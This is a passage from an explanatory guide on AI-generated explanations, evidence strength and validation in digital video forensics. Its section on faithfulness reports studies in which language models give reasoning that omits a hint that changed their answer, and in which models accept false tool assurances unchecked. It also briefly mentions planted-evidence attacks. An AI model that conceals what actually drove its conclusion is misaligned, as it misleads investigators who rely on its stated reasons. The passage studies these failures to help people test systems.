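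The system builds its explanation from the same arguments it used to reach its conclusion. In Bex's example, it tells a buyer that the case does not count as fraud because the buyer has not yet waited five days. The buyer can check this against a calendar and dispute it. According to the Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an official Dutch listing last changed in November 2025, the system can also show which legal rules led it to ask a question and why it skipped another. People can ignore the advice, and the police process every report regardless.

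Exceptions can have their own exceptions. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) gives an example in which a complaint counts against a web shop unless the customer has withdrawn it, but a withdrawn complaint still counts if the police know the owner. A full explanation of such a case soon becomes long. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), which the Dutch police helped to fund, proposes two ways to shorten it. The system can report only the arguments necessary for the conclusion, or a set sufficient to support it. Either could help a busy detective, although a short version may leave out the exception that the detective knows about.

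The system can raise only the exceptions that somebody has written down, and an argument that leaves out an exception looks as complete as one that includes them all. Users' reactions are a poor guide to whether anything is missing, since *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) found that explanations of any kind made people trust the advice more.

### Explaining probabilities and scores

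Some systems calculate their conclusions, so they have no chain of rules to print as an explanation. A Bayesian network, for example, is a diagram of uncertain facts connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each fact. When the user enters a finding, the software updates the probabilities of all the other facts. Few people can follow how dozens of tables produced the result, even if the result is sound.

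*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Digital Forensics*, by Kelly, Sachan and colleagues, mentions two ways to make such a network readable in legal cases. Vlek and colleagues build the network out of scenarios, so that its parts correspond to a story. In one story about the bar clip, the witness films the fight, cuts the video in an editor and emails it. In another, the witness updates the phone, films the fight and emails the file untouched. The software can then report how probable each story is and which findings favour it. Timmer and colleagues instead derive a support graph from the network to show how the evidence bears on a hypothesis. A reader can turn this graph into arguments.

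A detective can compare either version with what the witness says. Neither version shows where the probabilities came from, and a guess in one of the tables can decide the outcome. A story may also persuade because it is coherent, even when its probability is low. Putting that probability into words is a separate problem.

Feature scores are the usual way to explain machine-learning models whose workings nobody can read directly. Kelly and colleagues describe two common methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to the case, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the original model for similar cases. SHAP divides the output among the features.

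Suppose a model gives the average file a score of 0.30 for editing and the bar clip 0.90. SHAP divides the difference of 0.60 between two features, the order of the atoms and the extra atom. With only the order known, the score would be 0.70, and with only the extra atom known, it would be 0.60. If SHAP adds the order first, the order contributes 0.40 and the extra atom the remaining 0.20. If it adds the extra atom first, each contributes 0.30. SHAP averages over the two sequences, so the order gets 0.35 and the extra atom 0.25. For a model with many features, it calculates or estimates the average over all possible sequences.

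The scores measure how much the model's output depends on each feature, but they do not show why that feature should indicate editing. They look more informative than they are because they always add up, even if the model learned from a poor collection of files.

### One clip, four explanations

In the update case, the system wrongly attributed the clip to an editing program because the library's 40 originals from that phone all predated the update. Different systems might give the four explanations below for that result.

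| Form | What the detective reads |
|---|---|
| Rule trace | Rule 12 applied: `moov` comes before `mdat` and contains an extra atom. Rule 31 applied: this pattern matches the editing program and none of the 40 originals from this model. Conclusion: not camera original. |
| Argument | The pattern matches the editing program, which supports editing. An update to the phone's software could also explain it. The library has no originals recorded after the latest update. |
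| Feature scores | Average file 0.30. Order of atoms +0.35. Extra atom +0.25. Score for editing 0.90. |
| Language model | The file's structure does not match videos from this phone and closely resembles files from the editing program. Someone probably opened the clip there and saved a new copy, perhaps after trimming it. |

The rule trace gives an examiner everything needed to repeat the comparison. A detective can do less with it, but might ask how old the 40 originals are. The trace doesn't include their age because no rule used it.

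Of the four, only the argument gives the detective an obvious next step, which is to ask the witness when the phone last updated. It can do this because a rule-writer thought of updates and wrote an entry for them. Without that entry, the detective would read only the argument's first sentence and have no reason to doubt it.

The feature scores give the detective almost nothing to check. An examiner can confirm that both features are in the file and learn that they led to the result, but can't find out what files the model was trained on.

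The language model's version is the easiest to read, and it sensibly suggests asking the witness whether they ever used the editing program. But it also mentions trimming, which nothing in the file supports. The model added this detail because people who open a clip in an editor often trim it, and the detective has no way to distinguish it from the details that the findings support.

### Whether the reason is the real one

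Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the conclusion. The rule trace in the table is completely faithful, even though the conclusion is wrong. A wrong conclusion with a faithful explanation is fairly safe in the long run, because an examiner who follows the trace will find the 40 outdated files.

Unfaithful explanations are harder to deal with. Suppose the case file includes a detective's note that the witness has lied before. A language model reads the note along with the technical findings, and the note leads it to favour the conclusion that the file was edited. The model then writes an explanation that discusses only the file's atoms. Every sentence is true, so an examiner can confirm each one and become more confident in the conclusion without learning that it depended on the note.

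This can happen because a language model produces its explanation the same way as its answer, by generating likely text. The explanation need not describe the computation behind the answer. Having the model write out its reasoning first often improves the answer, but the written steps may still omit something that influenced the answer. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists interpretability and invented output among the unsolved problems of using these models in forensics.

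Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old and current rates may differ, but anyone can repeat the test on a newer model.

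A laboratory can run a similar test on its own explainer. It should start with files whose history it knows, run each one several times to see how much the answers vary by chance, and then make one change at a time:

- Change the evidence that the explanation cites. If the model attributes its conclusion to the order of the atoms, give it the same findings with the order reversed. The conclusion should change or weaken.
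- Change something that should not matter, such as the file name or the detective's opinion of the witness. The conclusion should stay the same.

The same approach works for systems that highlight text. Bex describes a police classifier that marks the sentences behind its decision. In one made-up complaint, a buyer has not received two bottles of champagne and has not yet transferred the money. If the classifier labels this "not paid" and highlights the words about the transfer, a tester can delete those words and see whether the label changes.

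The results need careful interpretation. A conclusion may have two sufficient reasons, so it may stay the same when one is removed, even if the explanation accurately described that reason's role. Reversing the atom order may also produce a combination that no real device writes, and the model may be responding to that unusual combination. A failure on the second test is easier to interpret. If the conclusion repeatedly changes when only the detective's opinion is changed, and the explanation never mentions that opinion, the explanation is unfaithful.

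### When the model trusts the tool

Many forensic products ask a language model to explain another tool's output, so the explanation depends on how the model treats that output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how models treat tool output when judging whether code contains a security flaw. They used 916 pairs of code samples, each with a flawed version and its repaired version, and ran 16,572 audits with eleven model set-ups from four vendors.

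Each model saw the code together with notes from an analysis tool. The researchers kept the code the same and changed the notes. Some notes were true, and others were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The model could detect either kind of false note by reading the code. Because the researchers compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, they could attribute a change in the verdict to the falsehood rather than to the presence of a note.

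False assurances caused some models to miss more flaws. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes but 64% with false assurances. Of the seven models that the researchers added later to confirm the result, four found significantly fewer flaws with false assurances, a drop of 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven set-ups. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the repaired code with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the check, which it found.

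The models' written answers fit this account. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. But when the researchers asked it in a separate step to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao conclude that the models missed false assurances mostly because they did not verify them against the code, although proving that a check is absent may also be somewhat harder than finding one that exists.

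Another model, qwen-plus, did not follow this pattern. It disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and at first the false assurances did not lower its accuracy. But its detection rate fell by 11 points on a later set of code, so a model that passes one test of this kind may fail another.

Liu and Gao also tried to fix the problem. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but on new code the gain was about 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Printing the line of code that contradicted the false note made no difference. The remedy that still worked on new code was to check every claim in a separate step and then show the model which ones the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true.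 For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

In forensic work, a false assurance might be "no signs of manipulation" for an edited video, or "all messages extracted" for a phone with an app the tool misread. The percentages from the code study may not carry over to video. The problem may well be worse in forensics, because the models in the study could read the code, while a model that explains a forensic report often has only the report and can't check an assurance against the original file. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the model the underlying findings and the coverage of the reference library, and by having a separate program or model call check each assurance before investigators see it.

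In an early trial, Liu and Gao found that the model's individual statements about the code were almost always correct. They found the mistakes in what it overlooked and how it weighed the rest. In several cases it abandoned its own correct judgement because of a note. A reviewer who checked the explanations sentence by sentence would have missed most of these errors.

### Translator or reasoner

Anyone who builds such a system has to decide whether the language model will determine the result or only put into words a result that rules and reference data have already determined.

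A translator is easiest to justify when the questions are narrow and the answer has serious consequences, as with the origin of a video file. Fixing the result first also makes the explanation much easier to test. A program can check that the text gives the same conclusion as the trace and cites only rules that fired. The model might still add a detail, such as the trimming, or omit a warning, but a reviewer can find either error by comparing two short documents. The translator's main limitation is that it will explain a wrong result as fluently as a right one, and it can't help when no rule covers the case.

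The case for a reasoner is strongest when nobody could write the rules in advance. No list of rules covers what people might mean in 50,000 chat messages, or how a nickname in one app relates to a payment in another. Clancey's doctors could not state the reasons for many of their own rules, and a system limited to what experts can write down leaves out the rest of what they know. A reasoner can also detect things the rules don't cover, such as the bar clip coming from a newer system version than anything in the library. However, the explanation a reasoner gives may not be how it actually reached its conclusion.

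The Dutch police combine methods, using machine learning to process messy text and using argumentation to draw the conclusion. Bex recommends this division more generally. *Automated generative AI-driven forensic analysis (AGAFA)* (2025) proposes a forensic framework that combines symbolic reasoning with language models and illustrates it with a potential use case.

For the bar clip, a good system would combine rules that determine the result with a language model that looks for objections but cannot change the result. If the model flags that the clip's system version is missing from the library, an examiner can confirm that in a minute, whether or not the model's stated reason for looking was the real one.

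## Saying how strong the evidence is

The software's sentence about the bar clip includes the phrase "strong support", which a detective could easily take to mean that someone probably edited the clip. Forensic scientists use "support" more narrowly, to mean how far a finding should move a person's opinion, whatever that opinion was beforehand. They measure support with the likelihood ratio.

### The likelihood ratio

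A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a test flags 90% of edited files and 1% of originals. A flag is then 90 times more probable for an edited file than for an original, so its likelihood ratio is 90. A pass is much weaker evidence that a file is original. The test passes 10% of edited files and 99% of originals, so a pass is only about 10 times more probable for an original.

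Bayes' rule combines the ratio with the odds before the test:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

If 10% of files like this one are edited, there is one edited file for every nine originals, so the odds that this one is edited start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by 90 gives 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If only 1% are edited, the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 90 gives 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%.

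| | 10% of files edited | 1% of files edited |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files that the test flags | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Originals that the test flags | 90 of 9,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a flagged file is edited | 91% | 48% |

Both columns use the same test and have the same ratio, but they differ in the base rate, which is the share of tested files that are edited. The first column might describe clips that a defence lawyer has already challenged, and the second every clip that the public uploads after a police appeal. More than half of the flagged files in the second group are originals, so nobody can conclude "probably edited" from "support for editing" without knowing where the file came from.

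The problem remains even with a bigger ratio. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example with a ratio of 10,000 and a list of 100,000 guns, each equally likely to have fired the bullet. The odds that any one gun fired it start at about 1 to 100,000, so even such a strong finding raises them to only about 1 to 10.

The detective usually has information about the starting odds that the software lacks, such as whether the witness had a reason to lie. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) therefore limits experts to the probability of the findings under each hypothesis and leaves the probability of the hypotheses to others. An output such as "91% likely to be edited" depends on an assumed base rate that the detective can't see.

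### Choosing the rival hypothesis

The ratio can change greatly depending on the rival explanation. In the update case, suppose the clip's arrangement of atoms appears in 90% of files from the editing program, 1% of originals from before the phone's update, and 95% of originals from after it. Compared with an older original, the finding favours editing by 90 to 1. Compared with a newer original, the ratio is slightly below 1, so the finding doesn't help decide whether the witness edited the clip.

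ENFSI points out that both hypotheses in a ratio may be false, and that the ratio has no bearing on any third hypothesis. If nobody can formulate an alternative, the expert should state that the report does not assess the value of the findings. ENFSI also warns against choosing an alternative because it produces a large number. The alternative "He has nothing to do with it" often produces one because it ignores innocent explanations for the traces.

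Systems that run dozens of tests can multiply the ratios only if the tests are independent, meaning that among originals, and also among edited files, a flag from one test does not make a flag from another more likely. Two flags with ratios of 90 would then combine to 8,100. Tests on the same file structure are rarely independent. If every file, original or edited, that sets off the first test also sets off the second, the second flag adds nothing and the combined ratio is still 90.

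### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is treating the probability of the evidence as the probability of a hypothesis. Someone who commits it might reason that the test flags only 1% of originals, so a flagged clip has a 1% chance of being an original. In the table, the real chance is 9% in the first group and 52% in the second.

A reader can make the same mistake with the ratio by turning "a flag is 90 times more probable if the file is edited" into "the file is 90 times more likely to be edited than original", which would be a probability of about 99%. The second statement leaves out the starting odds that Bayes' rule requires, so it is correct only if those odds were even.

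A language model that puts results into plain words could easily introduce this error, because the wrong sentence is shorter and answers the question the detective asked. A translator like the one described in the previous section should therefore work from a fixed sentence for the ratio, and a program should reject any text that presents the ratio as a probability of editing.

### Turning numbers into words

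Many laboratories report a phrase instead of a number, or alongside it. ENFSI's guideline gives an example scale. The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, which advises the FBI, has a different one in its *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* (2025).

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI | SWGDAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no support either way | uninformative |
| 2 to 10 | weak support | limited support |
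| 10 to 100 | moderate support | limited support |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong support | moderate support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong support | moderate support |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | very strong support | strong support |
| 1,000,000 and above | extremely strong support | very strong support |

Under ENFSI's rules, the expert estimates the two probabilities, divides one by the other and only then looks up the phrase, which must name the alternative. A primer for lawyers on the guideline (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two reports on the same shoeprint. The first states that the print "could have come from" the suspect's shoe, without giving the strength of the evidence. The second states that the findings strongly support the view that the print came from the suspect's shoe rather than an unknown one.

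A shared scale encourages laboratories to use the same word for the same number, which is SWGDAM's main reason for having one. But what each word means depends on the scale. ENFSI calls a ratio of 90 "moderate" and SWGDAM calls it "limited", while on a scale that psychologists use for a related measure, anything from 30 to 100 is "very strong evidence". According to *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023), the first scale dates from 1987, and later versions became more conservative as DNA typing produced much larger ratios.

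Magnet Forensics uses "strong support" in its account of automated analysis without giving a ratio, so a reader cannot place the phrase on either scale. On ENFSI's scale, a positive result from a test that catches 90% of edited files would count as "strong support" only if the test flagged no more than 9 in 10,000 originals. A library with 40 originals from the relevant phone is far too small to establish a rate that low.

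People who choose the phrase by judgement may choose one that is too strong. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalysed tests in which face examiners compared pairs of photographs and picked a phrase for each pair. They fitted a curve to the spread of answers for each pair, then calculated how much more often such answers occurred for photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people.

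In the ENFSI tests from 2018 and 2022, the highest calculated ratio for any pair was about 50. For that pair, 32 of 60 examiners chose "extremely strong support", although even the next weaker phrase stood for ratios from 100 to 10,000. Across the pairs with a ratio above 1, a median of 75% of examiners chose a phrase stronger than the calculated ratio supported. Tests from another provider gave ratios of up to 506.

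Some of these tests were made deliberately hard by using aged or masked faces, and the calculation pools examiners of differing skill, so stronger wording may be justified for the best examiners working with good photographs. Even so, a system trained on examiners' past reports will probably repeat any overstatement in them. It is safer to calculate the ratio from test files and take the phrase from a fixed table.

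### How people understand ratios and phrases

*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers that presented numerical likelihood ratios to readers. Most tested jurors, students or members of the public, and a few included criminal-justice professionals. The evidence was DNA, fingerprints, shoeprints or voice recordings, so the results may not apply exactly to video files.

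Many of the experiments compared three formats: the ratio itself, a verbal phrase, and the random match probability, which is the chance that an item picked at random from the relevant population would match, such as 1 in 1,000. Participants often gave their odds before and after reading the evidence. Dividing the second by the first gives the ratio they effectively used. For example, someone whose odds go from 1:4 to 2:1 has treated the evidence as having a ratio of 8.

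By this measure, people gave the evidence far too little weight in every format. A ratio of one million often had a median effect of less than 10. In one study by Bali and colleagues, participants read evidence with a ratio of 100 in each of the three formats, and the median effect was below 10 each time.

Part of this gap may come from how the experiments were designed. In several, participants judged guilt, although the ratio concerned only the source of a trace, and a person can accept a fingerprint match and still doubt that the suspect did it. In some, participants could answer only between 0 and 100%, which discourages extreme answers. Participants may also have discounted the ratio because they doubted the expert, which can be reasonable. Suppose a DNA match has a ratio of one million, but one comparison in 1,000 between different people ends in a false match because somebody swapped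 the samples. A reported match then has a ratio of only about 1,000. Even doubts of this size would not justify treating a ratio of one million as less than 10.

People's belief may also rise in one large step as the ratio grows. Ribeiro and colleagues tested ratios of 5, 55, 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Average belief was about the same for 5 and 55, and higher but roughly equal for the other three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 450, though nobody has tested this directly. If they are right, a detective would treat the flag with a ratio of 90 much like one with a ratio of 5. According to *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023), an experiment on fingerprint software found no step at all, and jurors gave similar answers for ratios from 10 to 100,000.

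Low ratios cause a different error, called the weak evidence effect, when experts put them into words. Martire and colleagues gave mock jurors evidence with a ratio of 4.5. Those who read the number thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, according to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*. Those who read that the evidence was "weak or limited" thought guilt less likely, although the evidence pointed towards it.

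In a later experiment by the same group, 64% of participants who read only a phrase showed the effect, compared with 13% of those who read a number. Printing the whole scale beside the phrase reduced the 64% to 32%. SWGDAM now tells laboratories to print the whole scale, never to give a phrase without its number, and to explain that limited support for one hypothesis is not support for the other. In the example, a pass on the test gives a ratio of about 10 in favour of an original, which is on the border between "weak" and "moderate". A detective who reads "weak support that the clip is original" may well become more suspicious of the witness, although the result should make the detective less suspicious.

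People seem more likely to commit the prosecutor's fallacy when they read numbers than when they read phrases, but the evidence is less clear. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, asked 541 people recruited online about DNA and shoeprint evidence, including whether certain interpretations of it were correct. At least one fallacious statement was accepted by 86% of those who had read a ratio, 78% of those who had read a random match probability and 26% of those who had read a phrase. The false statements resembled the numerical wording, so participants may have accepted them because they looked familiar. In Bali and colleagues' experiment, however, the rate for phrases was 84%.

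When researchers let people state their own odds instead, far fewer gave answers that fit the fallacy, between 2% and 17% in the two studies that Morrison and colleagues analysed. Legal experience makes the mistake less common but does not eliminate it. Taroni and Aitken showed people excerpts from real court transcripts, some of which contained the fallacy. Criminal-justice professionals accepted the fallacious excerpts as correct 15% of the time, forensic-science students 32% and forensic-medicine students 69%.

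Explaining what the ratio means has had little effect so far. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed participants a video of an expert who gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000 for a voice comparison. Some participants also heard an explanation of what the ratio meant. Of those who heard it, 7 of 232 updated their odds correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who did not. These counts leave out people who began at even odds, because for them the fallacy gives the right answer. The fallacy rate was 13% with the explanation and 17% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The design of the explanation may partly account for the weak effect, since its first worked example began at even odds.

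Charts have done no better. Nance and Morris gave jurors a ratio of 25, and its median effect was between 4.5 and 9.0. With a chart that converted starting probabilities into final ones, the median effect was between 4.1 and 5.4.

The format of a conclusion may matter less when people read a complete report. *Current state: Assessing DNA results considering transfer*, a review of DNA evidence, describes a study in which Bali and Martire gave participants an entire expert report. The format of the report's conclusion made no significant difference to how much weight participants thought the whole report deserved. The study does not show that they understood the conclusion.

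Telling people how often a familiar method fails can reduce excessive trust in it. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, summarises an experiment with eight versions of a case, which varied the type of evidence, the form of the conclusion, and whether the jury instructions mentioned error rates. Participants gave fingerprints more weight than voice comparison, but learning about fingerprint errors reduced that weight. This suggests that error rates are most useful to investigators who already trust the software.

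### Strength, error rate and stated confidence

An AI system can attach three percentages or scores to one answer, and a detective may take them all to mean "how sure we are". The likelihood ratio measures how strongly one finding supports one hypothesis over another. An error rate is how often the system fails on a set of test files. A language model's stated confidence is a number or phrase the model generates about its own answer.

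The flag test shows how misleading an overall error rate can be. It classifies 98.1% of files correctly when 10% are edited, and 98.9% when 1% are edited. Accuracy rises because the second group consists almost entirely of originals, which the test nearly always passes. But the chance that a flagged file is edited falls from 91% to 48%.

For a test that only flags or passes files, the ratio comes directly from its two error rates. Most systems, however, calculate a score first. A file that barely crosses the threshold might have a ratio of 3, and a file far above it might have a ratio of 5,000, but the error rate averages over both. Morrison and colleagues therefore argue that ratios and classification error rates are not interchangeable, and that systems that produce ratios need tests designed for ratios.

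Investigators still need error rates, because a ratio calculated from the file's features doesn't account for failures such as loading the wrong file. US courts also look for error rates. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) quotes an official note to the federal rule on expert testimony that advises judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

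Stated confidence is the hardest of the three to interpret. When a model writes "95% confident", it produces those words in the same way as the rest of its answer. The figure may be the chance that the clip was edited or the chance that the model read the tool's output correctly, or it may not correspond to anything measurable. In the phone-data example near the start, the system gave a confidence score of 10 out of 10 to an email address that did not match the database.

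A developer can check whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 answers given with 95% confidence are correct. Confidence that passes this check is useful, but only for cases similar to those checked. Suppose a model states 91% confidence whenever the test flags a file, and is perfectly calibrated on a collection where 10% of files are edited. In a police force where 1% of files are edited, the model would still state 91% confidence, but only 48% of those answers would be correct.

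### A statement for the detective

No experiment has yet identified the best wording, so a laboratory should test possible wordings on its own investigators before adopting one. The version below assumes that the flag test produced the result for the bar clip. It gives the number before the phrase, names the rival hypothesis, and lists the gaps that could change the detective's next step.

> The test flagged this file. In trials, it flagged 90 of every 100 edited files and 1 of every 100 originals from this model of phone. A flag is about 90 times as probable if someone edited the file as it is if the file came straight from a phone running system version 7 or earlier. This is moderate support for editing on the ENFSI scale, which runs from weak to extremely strong. The figure of 90 is not the probability that someone edited the file, which also depends on the other evidence in the case.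 We have not tested originals from version 8, and the test might flag those too. We have not examined the picture or sound, and this test cannot show whether the fight was real or staged. Before relying on this result, we recommend finding out which version the phone was running when it recorded the clip. If it was version 8, or nobody knows, we recommend asking an examiner to compare the clip with new recordings from the same phone.

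## Testing the system's conclusions before investigators use them

The statement for the detective relies on the test having flagged 90 of every 100 edited files and 1 of every 100 originals. Somebody has to measure those rates, using files already known to be edited or original, before a detective acts on them. Forensic laboratories call this validation. Most of the decisions that affect the validation result are made before anyone runs the software.

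### The question and the test files

In *Evaluating Results from Automated Systems in Forensic Science*, Bollé starts by asking whether a system suits both the question and the data. For the bar clip, a usable question would be "When a phone video reaches the police by email or through a messaging app, how often does the software correctly report whether someone edited it?" The broader question "Can the software authenticate video?" is too vague to test.

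WhatsApp rebuilds the files it carries, so "not camera original" is correct for a clip sent through it, but a detective would be wrong to take this to mean that the witness edited the clip. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as the right answer for each kind of file before they collect any. SWGDE's guidance on video does not cover the audio track and recommends authenticating it separately, so a test that includes no replaced soundtracks cannot support claims about sound.

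Testers can be most certain of the ground truth when they make the test files themselves. They record videos on known phones, keep the originals, edit copies and log every change. Files from old cases are more realistic, but neither a conviction nor an examiner's opinion proves what happened to a file. The test files also must not be in the system's reference library or training data, or the test will partly measure memorization.

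The collection should include files that the system is likely to get wrong. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues ran a blinded test of forensic platforms on 100 authentic, altered and AI-generated images. The platforms caught most of the manipulation but sometimes treated traces of harmless processing as suspicious. On another 150 images, AI classifiers rarely misjudged real pictures but missed many deepfakes, including every sampled one from HeyGen, an AI video service. A test without harmlessly processed images or HeyGen deepfakes would have missed both problems. *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* reports a similar weakness. The researchers loaded deepfakes of actors into forensic software, which filed some of them under the real person.

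Testers should keep two collections of case files, one that resembles ordinary casework and one that is deliberately hard, and report the results separately. A pooled score would depend on how many hard files they happened to include.

### Scoring "inconclusive"

Slides on proficiency tests released by the US Department of Justice list six possible outcomes when an examiner compares two items. If the items really match, the examiner can identify them correctly, eliminate them wrongly or reach no conclusion. If they don't match, the examiner can exclude them correctly, identify them wrongly or reach no conclusion. The same scheme works for video. Suppose a system examines 100 edited files and 100 originals:

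| | Edited files | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Inconclusive | 25 | 18 |

The system's accuracy is 75% if inconclusive answers count as wrong, 96% if the testers leave them out, and 97% if they count as correct. Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the results can therefore pick the one that gives the score they want. A developer can also raise the 96% figure by making the system answer "inconclusive" more often, which leaves more files for the examiners. Publishing all six counts lets readers apply whichever rule suits their work.

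The test should include some files whose correct answer is "unknown", such as videos from a phone that the reference library does not cover. A definite answer for one of these files should count as a failure even if it happens to be true, because the system had no grounds for it.

Language models add another difficulty because they often surround a wrong answer with caveats. In their tests of planted evidence, Breitinger and colleagues counted an error as a successful attack unless the model gave a warning specific enough to direct the examiner to the error. Validation tests could use the same rule, giving credit for a warning such as "the library has no originals from version 8" but not for "results may contain errors."

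### Running the system and comparing it with people

The testers then lock the software version and settings, run every file, and save every output. They run a language model several times on each file because its answers vary between runs. Anyone who has to sort its written answers into categories should do so without knowing the ground truth.

A system's error rate is more informative when compared with the error rates of the people who would otherwise do the work. *Measuring the performance of computer vision artificial intelligence to interpret images*, a medical study, offers a good design for this comparison. It tested an AI system, pharmacy staff and pharmacy clients on the same 854 photographs of home HIV tests. An expert panel's readings served as the ground truth, so if the panel misread a photograph, a correct reading of it would be counted as an error.

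The panel found 44 positive tests. The AI system caught all 44, while the staff missed one and the clients missed three. But the AI system also called about ten negative tests positive, which neither the staff nor the clients did. The best reader depends on whether a missed infection or a false alarm does more harm. Video analysis has a similar trade-off between missing an edit and wrongly suspecting a witness.

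A forensic version would give the same files to the system, to examiners and to detectives working alone. The detectives' scores would show how much room there is for improvement. If they do little better than guessing, even a modestly accurate system could help, but measuring the benefit would require a separate test in which detectives see the system's answers. Laboratories should recruit examiners specifically for this comparison instead of using results from commercial proficiency tests. According to the Department of Justice slides, anyone who buys such a test can take part, and laboratories may use the samples for training.

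### The evaluation of Magnet Verify

Magnet Forensics has tested Verify's automated analysis against examiners and published the study in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*. The company's press release, *Magnet Forensics Launches Magnet AI Research Lab To Provide Peer-Backed Evidence* (Forensic Focus, 2026), describes the design. Twenty trained examiners each judged whether 14 videos were authentic. The set mixed untouched recordings with edited clips, videos from social media and AI output, and some of the files were deliberately difficult. The researchers then checked the examiners' opinions and the software's conclusions against the known ground truth for each file.

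Magnet Forensics summarizes the result by saying that the software "performs 22% better than a human". The humans were trained examiners, so the figure does not compare the software with detectives. The company's summary omits both scores and does not specify whether 22% is a relative improvement or a difference in percentage points. If the examiners averaged 60%, for example, the software scored about 73% on the first reading and 82% on the second. A buyer should check the paper for both scores and for how inconclusive answers were scored. If examiners chose "inconclusive" more often than the software did, the scoring rule alone could account for much of the gap.

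The number of files matters more than the wording. Each of the 14 files accounts for about 7 percentage points, so a lead of 22 points is a difference of roughly three files. Twenty examiners judging 14 files give 280 opinions, enough to show how much examiners differ on those files. The software gave only 14 answers, and a different choice of hard files could have changed its score considerably.

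The study also covered only one part of the work, interpreting authentication data. If the examiners and the software worked from the same test results, a gap in the reference library would have led both to wrong conclusions, and the comparison would not have revealed it.

Company staff carried out at least part of the research. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' conference programme, *Digital & Multimedia Sciences*, lists Brandon Epstein and Bertram Lyons as presenters of the study. Epstein works for Magnet and co-founded Medex Forensics, which Magnet acquired in 2024. This is no reason to dismiss the result, and the paper was peer reviewed, but reviewers rarely rerun experiments. A test by an outside laboratory on its own files would be stronger evidence.

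Published tests appear to be uncommon. A white paper from Ronin4n6Labs, Gregory Wales's research site, used vendors' public documentation to identify machine learning in forensic tools and found no forensic validation or error rates for it. Some vendors may have run tests that they keep private, but a buyer can't assess those.

Epstein argues in *We're holding AI to a standard to which we've never held humans* that concerns about training data, bias and explainability should subside as AI tools repeatedly produce correct evidence. Epstein has a point about the double standard, given how long firearms examiners testified without measured error rates. But a tool's success on tested files does not show that it will work on files from a phone nobody tested. An explanation listing the originals used for comparison may be an examiner's only chance to notice that none came from that phone.

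The study did not test how detectives respond to wrong answers, so it does not address over-reliance. Software that outperforms examiners could increase over-reliance, because detectives who hear about the 22% figure have less reason to question a result.

### How much a clean record proves

If the software examines 300 originals and flags none of them, its true rate of false flags could still be about 1%. At that rate, it would have a 99% chance of passing each original and about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians give 1% as the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of originals tested gives a quick estimate of this limit, though it is slightly too high when few originals are tested.

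| Tests without an error | Upper limit on the true error rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if Verify classified all 14 files correctly, it could still misclassify up to nearly one in five files of the same kind. The AI system that caught all 44 positive HIV tests could still miss up to 6.6% of positive tests. Both limits come from the number of relevant cases, so the 810 other photographs in the HIV study don't lower the 6.6%. The study reports a range of 91.5% to 94.9% for the clients' 93.2% detection rate, apparently calculated from all 854 photographs. The range should be based on the 44 positives alone, which gives about 81% to 99%.

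By the same arithmetic, a test that catches 90% of edited files provides "strong support" on ENFSI's scale only if it wrongly flags no more than 9 in 10,000 originals. To establish this with 95% confidence, a laboratory would have to test about 3,300 originals with no false flags. One false flag would raise the number required to more than 5,000.

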